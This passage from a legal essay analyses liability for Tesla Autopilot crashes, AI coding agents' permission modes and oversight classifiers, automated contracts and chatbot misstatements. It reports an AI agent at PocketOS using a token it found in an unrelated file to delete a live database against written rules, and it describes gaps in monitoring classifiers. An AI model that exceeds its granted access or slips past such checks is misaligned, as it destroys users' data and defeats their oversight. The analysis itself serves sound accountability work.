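On 20 February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the trial evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (case number 26-10858, according to Electrek). Tesla's supporters filed their briefs on 9 July.

In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, makes the fullest case for that view. The groups argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features and then drove recklessly, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the result. An ordinary driver who is pressing the accelerator does not expect the car to take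 back control.

The groups also point out that safety features can create risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for dangers that do not exist, and the car behind may run into it. Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the product was made, and the groups say that road restrictions and camera-based driver monitoring were not industry custom in 2019. They also see the verdict's incentives as unjust. The jury held Tesla liable because it had offered one advanced feature and not others, so a manufacturer that wants to avoid lawsuits might offer none. Tesla had made the same point more bluntly to Judge Bloom, saying that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

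The argument about what cars could do in 2019 works well against the theory that the Tesla should have braked. It is weak against the theory that Autosteer should not have been available on that road, because General Motors' system already limited the roads on which it was available. The claim that McGee overrode every safety feature goes further than the facts both sides accepted, because the software was still steering.

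An alert, unlike braking, would not have taken control from anyone. The car detected the stop sign about 61 meters away, a little over two seconds before reaching it, and the Tahoe was farther on. Moore thought an audible alert when the car detected the obstacles would have given McGee time to avoid the crash or at least slow down considerably. Tesla could reply that McGee had already heard five audible warnings on that drive and had grown used to them, but those warnings were about his inattention. An alert that the road was ending would have given him information he did not have.

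The plaintiffs' strongest argument is that Tesla designed the misuse into the product. Autopilot let a driver speed up while the software kept steering, on a road where Autosteer was unsuitable according to the manual, and a driver who ignored its warnings could cancel the penalty in a few minutes. Tesla's publicity also encouraged misuse. The company had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons", and two days before the crash Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

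The publicity is weaker evidence about McGee than about drivers in general. There was no evidence that he had seen the video, and he did not think that Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job. But the design did not depend on what he had watched or read, and the plaintiffs have the stronger argument on liability.

Tesla's position on punitive damages is stronger. Florida allows them in car-defect cases only when the maker showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that Tesla's conduct was not that reckless because it complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was less at fault than the driver.

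In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, describing the technology as "state-of-the-art". Judge Bloom declined to follow that decision. She said the *Banner* court had lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done so.

The strikeouts help Tesla's opponents here, but they also show that Tesla had a system, though a weak one, for catching inattentive drivers. Building an inadequate safeguard is careless, but carelessness alone does not show a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter.

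Even if the court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Tesla argues that Florida caps them at three times the compensation awarded against Tesla itself, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation, about $43 million. If the court instead multiplied the victims' whole loss, including the two-thirds that the jury attributed to McGee, the cap would be well above $200 million. So the driver's share of the fault may affect punitive damages as well as compensation.

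### The pedal in Katy

In the fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver also overrode the software with the accelerator, but he pressed it all the way down. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the pedal was still down after the impact.

Fortune reported that the NTSB's preliminary findings suggested the software was not to blame. A summary in The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went further, wrongly stating that the agency had found the driver, not the software, to be the cause. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, and NHTSA had opened its own investigation.

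Prosecutors formally charged the driver, Michael Butler, on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The family of Martha Avila, the 76-year-old woman who died in her home, sued Tesla within days of the crash. They allege that the car and its driver-assistance technology were defective and that the car accelerated by itself. The last allegation is now much harder to prove, because the family would have to show that the recorded pedal position was wrong.

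Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* compares the two crashes. In both, the driver was going well above the speed limit on an ordinary road with his foot on the accelerator, and the car went straight off the end of the road into a large object in plain view. The post raises the possibility that the Katy car, like McGee's, failed to react to the end of the drivable road. But the plaintiffs' strongest argument in *Benavides* does not apply to the Katy crash, because Tesla offers Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for residential streets as well as highways.

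### How hard the driver pressed, and why

Nkozi Knight, commenting on the Marquette post, argued that the crashes are legally different because flooring the accelerator is "active human control" rather than passive supervision. On this view, analysis of the Katy case should start with the driver's responsibility and treat the car's failure to brake or cut power as secondary.

Knight is right that the extent of the override matters. McGee's light pressure on the pedal changed the speed but left the software steering. Many people would want to drive faster than 45 mph on an open road, and Tesla had programmed the car to keep steering when they did, to display a warning after six seconds, and to resume cruise control when the driver lifted his foot. A manufacturer cannot easily call a driver's conduct extraordinary when it has programmed a message for it. Full acceleration to more than 70 mph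 on a 30 mph street is much less predictable as a deliberate choice, and it leaves far less of the driving to the software.

But pedal depth alone can mislead, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will push it harder as the danger gets closer. Drivers have long made this mistake, so manufacturers should expect it. The reason for the override therefore matters too, and in Katy it is unclear. According to The Next Web, Butler told police that he had passed out, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough".

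If Butler floored the pedal because he thought the software was too timid, the act was entirely his, and Tesla has a good argument that his conduct was a superseding cause. Tesla could expect impatient drivers to speed up, but could hardly expect them to use full power toward the end of a residential street. The searches do not prove that this happened, since a driver who had complained about the software could still faint at the wheel a week later.

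If he did pass out and his foot came down on the pedal, he made no choice. Like the courier who blacks out, he might not count as the driver in a criminal court, unless he was at fault for getting behind the wheel. The claim against Tesla would be stronger, because a system that depends on a supervisor should be able to detect when the supervisor is unconscious, and a medical emergency at the wheel is rare but not extraordinary. The family would still have to show that better monitoring could have worked in time, which would depend on how long he had been unconscious before the car accelerated.

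If he pressed the wrong pedal, he may have been careless, but Tesla would struggle to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable. In the manual for McGee's 2019 Model S, Tesla already described a feature called Obstacle-Aware Acceleration, which reduced acceleration when the car detected an object directly in its path. Tesla warned that the feature was not designed to prevent a collision, but the feature shows that the company had considered drivers who accelerate toward something solid. If Butler's car had a similar feature, the family could ask why it did not slow the car before the car reached the house, without having to prove that the software caused the acceleration.

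## The three tests applied to an AI agent that uses tools

In the car cases, a human and a machine share one task, and the data usually show which of them was steering or braking. Someone who uses an AI agent hands over a whole task, and the software may or may not ask about the steps. The three tests still work, but they apply to different facts. Engagement state means the agent's run state and permission mode. Control authority depends on credentials, permitted tools, spending limits and the stop button. An override is the human's approval, correction or interruption, or the failure to make one.

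Texas law makes an engaged driving system the operator of the car, but no statute does the same for AI agents. If a step in an agent's run was not the supervisor's act, a court has to look to the deployer, the developer or whoever else supplied the means.

### What was switched on

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the settings of its coding agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the project folder without asking, and users can write rules that approve other kinds of command in advance. In plan mode, it studies a project and proposes changes, but ordinarily makes none until the user approves the plan. A mode for automated pipelines blocks any action that would otherwise prompt the user, so a scheduled job never waits for a person. The bypassPermissions mode removes nearly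 all the prompts and checks.

Knowing which actions such an agent could take without asking permission is more useful than knowing that it was "on". Autopilot can also be described as "on" when the driver has canceled only the steering, so the word doesn't show which functions the system was controlling.

Auto mode is harder to assign to a level. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews proposed actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request or look destructive. At Level 2 the human supervises, but here software does that too. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, much as a Level 3 car issues a transition demand. Yet Anthropic warns against treating auto mode as "a replacement for review on sensitive operations", which resembles Level 2. A user who relied on the Level 3 features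 of the design could argue much as McGee did when he called Autopilot his copilot.

The user can change the mode in the middle of a run with one keyboard shortcut. The mode can also change less visibly. Where auto mode is available, the first option for approving a plan also switches the session to it, so a single click approves the plan and hands the review of every later step to the classifier. Claude Code does handle well a mode change that comes while the classifier is still checking an action. It discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested and normally asks the user instead. It can do this because a pending command, unlike a moving car, can wait for an answer.

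Often the user has not chosen the mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user had already set another default. A user who kept the default settings therefore approved commands one by one in July but not in September. Anthropic shows a notice the first time, but reading it is weak evidence that the user chose the mode.

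### Who holds the controls

The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, separates three layers of control. The developer writes the agent's standing instructions and decides whether it asks for confirmation. The deployer supplies credentials and sets transaction limits, and the user makes the request. In practice, all three influence most of the controls.

| Control | User | Deployer | Developer |
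|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Picks one and can switch during a run | Sets a default or forbids a mode | Builds the modes and picks the starting one |
| Credentials | Signs in, or leaves passwords where the agent can read them | Issues and revokes them | Builds, or omits, a check on passwords the agent finds |
| Permitted tools | Approves or blocks kinds of action | Connects the agent to company systems | Reserves some actions that no mode approves automatically |
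| Spending limits | States a budget in the request | Caps the card or account | Requires confirmation before payment, or does not |
| Stop button | Presses it | Cuts off the agent's access | Determines what happens to work in progress |

The outside service that receives a tool call also has control. A bank or a cloud host decides what a given password can do and whether a large deletion takes effect immediately.

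A written instruction is much weaker than any of these controls. Anthropic explains that the software enforces Claude Code's permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt, such as "never delete anything", influence what the model attempts without changing what the software allows. Auto mode partly enforces such instructions, because its classifier will block a deployment if the user has said to wait for her review. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and it can lose the instruction when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. The user has still forbidden the deployment, so her legal authority is intact, but the classifier no longer enforces her instruction, and she may not know this.

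In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 30 experts and conclude that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, an understanding of the situation, authority, and procedures to follow. They warn that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the event that mattered was an earlier tool call recorded in another company's log. Drivers rarely have this problem because they can look through the windshield regardless of what the dashboard shows, whereas an agent's supervisor sees mostly what the software displays.

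### What a click is worth

Approving an agent's action differs from pressing a car's accelerator because approval lets the machine's proposal go ahead unchanged. An approval has more power than a Waymo remote assistant's answer because the action cannot happen without approval. Editing a proposed step is better evidence of control than approving it, because the person must have read the step. An unanswered prompt holds the action back in Manual mode, but in auto mode the action goes ahead unless the classifier or the user stops it.

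Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted in 5 percent of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may instead interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. The data also come from a period when Manual mode was the default.

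Human supervisors look less careful in Anthropic's August announcement. Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them, so they can say no when they care about what they are reviewing. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

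Anthropic also reported an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than people guarding their own data. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its new default was safer. But the fall in refusals over a session matches what the NTSB found about people who monitor reliable machines. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the classifier would still have let 11 percent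 of the commands through.

These figures should affect how much weight a court gives to a user's approval. An approval is good evidence that the step was the user's act if the prompt stated what would happen, the user had time to read it, and she had not already answered 50 other prompts. The log can show all of this, including the seconds between the prompt and the click. If she clicked within a second, at the end of a long series, the log proves little more than that she let the step happen.

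A user's careless click can still be a fault, and she may owe something for it even if a court hesitates to call the deletion hers. If reflexive clicks never counted against users, they would have no reason to read what they approve. But the developer can hardly object that such a click was unexpected when 86 percent of testers approve a dangerous command. Careless approval is then a foreseeable override, and a design that depends on attentive approval invites it, as Autopilot's did in *Benavides*. Moving the review to a classifier avoids this problem, but the developer can then no longer say that the user approved the action, because its own software did.

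### One run, step by step

Suppose Dana organizes events for a training company. Her employer has bought an AI agent from a software firm and connected it to the company's email, its shared drive and a payment card with a $2,000 limit. The agent can run searches without approval but needs approval to send emails or make payments.

| Time | Step | Engagement | Control authority | Override | Whose act |
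|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Dana asks for a replacement caterer for 60 people, for at most $1,200 | Not yet running | Dana | None | Dana's |
| 9:01 | The agent searches the web and the shared drive | Running, with searches approved in advance | Employer set the rule | None needed | Dana's, by means her employer chose |
| 9:05 | It drafts a request for quotes; Dana changes 60 to 65 and approves | Waiting for approval | Dana | Edit | Dana's |
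| 9:12 | It drafts a reply that names a confidential client; Dana approves within a second | Waiting for approval | Dana, on paper | Reflexive approval | Dana's, on weak evidence |
| 9:13 | Dana clicks "don't ask again" for email and goes into a meeting | Email now runs unattended | Dana, using the developer's option | Approval in advance | Dana's choice of setting |
| 9:31 | The agent emails a caterer the guests' names and allergies | Running unattended | Dana could stop it but is not watching | Foreseeable failure to step in | Disputed |
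| 9:40 | It asks to pay a $1,150 deposit; Dana approves on her phone | Waiting for approval | Dana, within her employer's cap | Approval without sight of the refund terms | Dana's payment |
| 9:44 | It finds a colleague's password on the drive and uses it to cancel the old caterer, for a $400 fee | Running, outside any approval | Employer left the password; developer built the safeguards | No chance to step in | Not Dana's |
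| 9:45 | Dana sees an alert and presses stop | Stopping | Dana | Interruption | Dana's, but too late |
| 9:46 | An email already in the queue goes out | Off, according to the screen | Developer | The stop had no effect | Developer's |

The 9:31 email is the hardest to attribute. Dana had approved emails as a class, so her employer or the caterer could say that she approved this one. But when she clicked, she had seen two short messages about quotes and prices, and nothing suggested that her approval would also cover a file of medical details. The developer chose to treat a two-line message and an attached spreadsheet as one kind of action. A better design would have asked again when the agent first attached a file. The stronger view is that Dana is responsible for ordinary emails about catering and the developer has to explain the spreadsheet, but a court could reasonably go the other way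 if the button's label mentioned attachments.

The deposit at 9:40 is Dana's act even though she did not know it was nonrefundable. She saw the payee and the amount, and people often pay for things without reading the terms. The missing terms are relevant to whether she was careless and whether the developer's phone screen was defective.

By 9:44 the answer has changed, although the agent is still running and pursuing the goal Dana set. She did want the old caterer replaced, so the cancellation arguably served her purpose. But nobody had given the agent that password, and she had no chance to refuse. Yao looks for the point where a run leaves the authorized undertaking, and this is probably that point.

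The 9:46 email resembles the Autopilot crashes in which the system switched off just before impact. Under a test based on the system's state at the moment of harm, the agent would count as off and Dana as in charge. But she had done all she could, and only the developer could have made the stop button clear the queue.

Florida's original rule for cars would make the whole run Dana's act because she started it. The rule suits an agent's user better than a taxi passenger, because the user writes the task herself and chooses how loosely to word it. But it gives the wrong answer at 9:44, because the task Dana chose did not involve a colleague's password.

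### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. He says the agent was Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and that it was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of a system) when it met a credential that did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

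To do so, it used an access token, a kind of password for software, it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and required no confirmation. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

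In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that its system had treated the command like any other properly authenticated request. The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had complained that every Railway token was all-powerful. Railway said it also offered narrower tokens, some limited to a single environment, but admitted that its token-creation process did not make the choice obvious. As Railway describes them, the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there, so Crane was partly right.

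Railway recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). People who deleted data through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway then extended this delay to commands sent by software (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Cursor and Anthropic do not appear to have replied publicly.

Crane does not say which permission setting the agent was running under. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critical commentary, blames PocketOS as well. It says that Cursor's guardrails do not apply to commands on a user's pre-approved list, and that teams like PocketOS turn the protections off. If someone at PocketOS had approved commands of this kind in advance, which the log would show, the deletion would look more like Dana's 9:31 email than like the stolen password.

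PocketOS had used its legal authority to forbid the act, through written rules that barred destructive commands nobody had requested. But the token allowed those commands, and Brinsa observes that access usually determines how much damage is possible. Nobody at PocketOS had a practical opportunity to intervene during those nine seconds. They had opportunities earlier, when they stored the token where the agent could read it and when they relied on backups kept in the same volume as the data. Railway had the last good chance to prevent the loss, because it could have applied the 48-hour delay that its website already used.

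The human lapse here was leaving a powerful token within the agent's reach, and the agent's use of it was foreseeable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an agent's use of a credential it happens to find as an example of what it calls overeager behavior. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion should not have been possible and that the company had tests for this.

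The deletion was therefore not the act of the agent's supervisor, unless the missing log contains a record of them approving it in advance. For the rental firms, it is still sensible to treat it as PocketOS's act, because PocketOS chose the tools it used to run their service and the firms had no say. Between PocketOS and its suppliers, the tests point first to Railway, which could have delayed the command, and then to Cursor, whose guardrails did not stop it.

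When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated a list of the rules it had broken, and the press made much of this "confession". A court should give the list little weight, because Crane's question invited an admission and a language model writes an explanation of its conduct the same way it writes anything else. The command itself, with its time and its token, is far better evidence.

In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Brinsa, he added that when companies claimed a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. PocketOS is a partial exception, because the agent broke its instructions but used access that people had given it.

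### Where the comparison with cars fails

A driver who takes over a car resumes a task he knows how to do. When an agent stops, the user may have nothing to resume. For example, the agent may have changed half of a customer list, and the user may not know which half. But a permission prompt can usually wait for hours without danger, so a rule like the ten-second transition period has no purpose here. This counts against users, because a person who approved a dangerous step can seldom claim she had no time to think.

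A driver also responds to the road as she drives, whereas Dana's "don't ask again" approved emails that did not yet exist. Courts will have to decide how far advance approval extends, and auto mode's rules are a reasonable model. Under those rules, a user who wants to lift a block must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and her approval covers one action unless she makes it a standing approval. Approval should have to be more specific for actions that can do more harm.

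One person may also supervise many agents, each working faster than anyone can read. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, says that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. If ten agents each ask one question every two minutes, their supervisor has 12 seconds for each answer. She has little practical opportunity to control any one of them, though she may be at fault for having started ten.

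Cars can also often make themselves safe by stopping, but stopping an agent does not recall an email it has sent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the tool and on the effort or expense of reversing it, not on who authorized it. Railway made deletions by software reversible without changing the agent. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8 percent of the actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible. A stop button is useless for those actions once the call has gone out, so control over them belongs mostly to whoever could have added a delay or a request for confirmation before the call.

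A car's operational design domain has limits set in advance, but an agent can act on any system its tools and passwords give it access to. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes an equivalent for business software, in which a written policy sets the limits instead of road conditions, and the system returns to an earlier stable state instead of making a safe stop. It warns that the translation from cars "is not mechanical". In the PocketOS case, the test environment was supposed to be the limit, but the agent's software received no signal that the command had crossed it.

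### Levels of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to give agents numbered levels like those for cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base theirs on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the model's capability, so a very capable agent can have a low level of autonomy if it has to consult its user before each action.

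In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) tie liability to an agent's level of autonomy, using Britain's automated vehicle laws as their model. They grade an agent by how general its tasks are, who determines when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4 it begins to shift to developers, and at level 5 developers bear more of it, perhaps without proof of fault. The proposal is attractive because it would give developers who want to avoid the heavier liability a reason to build approval points and emergency stops, and would let insurers price policies before anything goes wrong.

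The brief is inconsistent about where the shift happens, since another passage leaves users liable at levels 1 to 3. Soder and colleagues also acknowledge larger problems. Britain authorizes a self-driving feature before anyone may rely on it, and no authority does that for AI agents. Cars work within a more limited domain, and researchers do not yet know how to measure an agent's autonomy well. A user who expected the developer to pay might deploy a highly autonomous agent carelessly, so Soder and colleagues would leave some liability with both. American law may already put some liability on the user. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that a person who delegates to an AI agent could be liable for choosing or supervising it negligently.

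The British model also gives less support to levels than the brief suggests, because a user-in-charge's immunity will depend on what the car was doing at the time, not on the grade of its equipment.

Researchers also disagree about what the numbers mean. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects rival scales. For Feng and colleagues, a level 3 agent takes the initiative and consults its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the accountability that an organization is willing to accept, and its level 3 means that humans supervise a task of several steps and can interrupt or reverse it. In the AAM/5C model, level 3 means acting without continuous supervision. On a scale that *Agents of Chaos* (2026) borrows, a level 3 agent must recognize when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a human, and the agents in that study did not meet this standard. If a contract or statute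 referred to "a Level 3 agent", a court would have to work out which meaning applied.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject levels of autonomy. They argue that autonomy depends on structure, because software either runs a model in a loop with access to tools or it does not. In their view, an old, small model that can write to a live database is more of an agent than the most advanced model used only to produce text. If regulators reserved the word "agentic" for levels 4 and 5, they would exempt level 3 systems that can already do the same damage. Osmond and Jego want the law to examine permissions, isolation from other systems, and the code that runs the loop.

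Their account fits PocketOS better than any scale of autonomy, because the token mattered more than the agent's independence. But they go too far in calling an agent "strictly bound by the system prompt" and the tools it receives. PocketOS's agent broke written rules and used a token that nobody had meant to give it. They also think a developer cannot foresee the intermediate steps of a run. That is true of the exact command, but Anthropic could describe the type of mistake.

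Levels could still help decide, before any harm occurs, which products need a stop button, a log or insurance. They are a poor way to decide whose act a particular step was, because one run can pass through several levels. Between 9:05 and 9:31, Dana went from editing the agent's emails to not seeing them, while using the same product.

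## Contracts and statements made by an AI agent

Suppose Dana's agent had accepted a caterer's quote instead of emailing the guest list. The caterer could claim its money without proving that Dana was watching or had approved the message. A person who uses an automated system to deal with others must ordinarily honor the agreements it makes, even if no human read them first, so courts in contract cases mostly don't have to decide whether the person or the system acted. Courts have begun to treat companies' automated statements in a similar way. The hard cases are those in which the system agrees to something its user would have refused.

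### Contracts nobody read

The Solicitors Journal cites *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 English case about a car park ticket machine, as early authority that a contract can be made through a machine but is between the operator and the customer.

In the United States, the main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form one with an individual. The term covers any program that acts without human review, including an AI agent, but it does not mean an agent in the legal sense. The drafters' official comments describe the program as a tool and hold whoever employs it responsible for the results. According to the comments, the intention needed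 to form a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and left courts to adapt the definition.

Section 10 lets individuals cancel some automated transactions they made in error. Suppose a man orders 100 chairs instead of 10 from a website that gives him no chance to catch the error. He can cancel if he promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return the chairs and has not benefited from them. The shop's terms cannot remove this right. But the section protects only an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's machine, so if his own AI agent orders 100 chairs instead of 10, he has to rely on the general law of mistake.

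### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. That December, the General Assembly recommended that all countries consider it. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and the accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) names no country that had done so.

Article 5 resembles section 14 of UETA in that a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the system did. Article 7 goes further and expressly covers attribution. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", and a surprising outcome is not enough by itself to change this. Under the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, taking into account who deployed the system, who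 controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the individual steps.

Under this rule, Heyneman would almost certainly be the user, not the company that runs his agent. He might object that he used the agent to find a speaking slot, not to buy a sponsorship, but that argument is weak because individual steps do not matter under the guide. Attribution does not settle liability, because the model law does not change the law of agency, the law of mistake or any claim against the system's supplier.

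Under Article 8, which countries may omit, the other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If an agent buying printer paper for an office of six ordered 40,000 reams, a supplier familiar with the office could not hold it to the order. If the agent ordered 40 reams instead of 4, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the office would have to pay unless another rule excused it.

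Businesses can also set their own rules by contract. The European Law Institute, working with UNCITRAL, is drafting standard clauses for automated deals between companies. The May 2026 version, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is a working draft that the Institute has not adopted.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

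The leading case on automated mistakes, from Singapore, involved Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing offers to buy and sell there. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and failed to update the program, which stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the offers ran low. Based on the few that remained, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency Ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

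The trading firm B2C2 used software that normally set its prices from other offers on Quoine's exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per Ether for when there were too few offers to work from. The software used that price in 13 trades when the market rate was about 0.04, and the exchange charged two customers about 3,092 bitcoin for Ether worth about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

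B2C2 won that claim by a majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine had argued unilateral mistake, a defense that applies when one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But no human on either side knew about the trades when the programs made them. The majority therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. It would also count the knowledge of anyone who learned of a mistake and let the program keep running to exploit it. Boonen had chosen his fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, not to trap a mistaken buyer. The majority also doubted that the customers had been mistaken about the price. It thought they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, which is a mistake about the circumstances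 and not about a term.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood on learning the facts. Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", which showed that he thought something had gone wrong. Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

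The majority's rule makes sense on an exchange. Traders there accept that programs will make deals too fast for anyone to review, and Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible. If a court could reopen any trade that later looked odd, buyers could not safely resell what they had bought.

Mance's approach suits AI agents better than the majority's, which depends on the software being deterministic. Deterministic software always produces the same output from the same input, so its output can be traced to a programmer's choice. An agent built on a language model does not work that way. Its engineers know nothing about the deal, and its user may know only the goal. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule on the user's state of mind but left the matter to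 judges.

### Statements by chatbots and search engines

An automated system can also cause loss by giving wrong information. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but refused the refund and argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

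British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt against Air Canada in 2024. The airline in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", as the law firm Lerners recounts, and treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. If the tribunal had accepted the argument, Moffatt would have had a claim only against the software, which nobody can sue.

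The claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness as well as a false statement and a loss from relying on it, so owning the chatbot was not enough to make the airline liable. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defense to such a claim, but not to a claim on a contract that the chatbot had made. The decision is also weak authority. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal academics, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

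*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishing companies to dubious practices, including subscription scams. The companies had not consulted the AI themselves. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. According to the judgment's published headnotes (LG München I, 2026), the summaries are Google's own content and not mere search results, so Google is directly liable and cannot use the legal protections for companies that host or index other people's material.

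According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court's written reasons were that the summaries use their own words, that they contained claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's position that the summaries reflect information already on the web. That defence is weak when a claim appears nowhere else, but it would be stronger if a summary had accurately repeated another site's lie. The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves, much as the Canadian tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check one part of a website against another.

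The ruling is a preliminary injunction, not an award of damages, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Google built the system, ran it and published the results under its own name, so the ruling leaves open who is legally responsible for a statement when the developer and the apparent speaker are different parties, as when a user's agent sends a message through another company's software.

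### The Davos sponsorship

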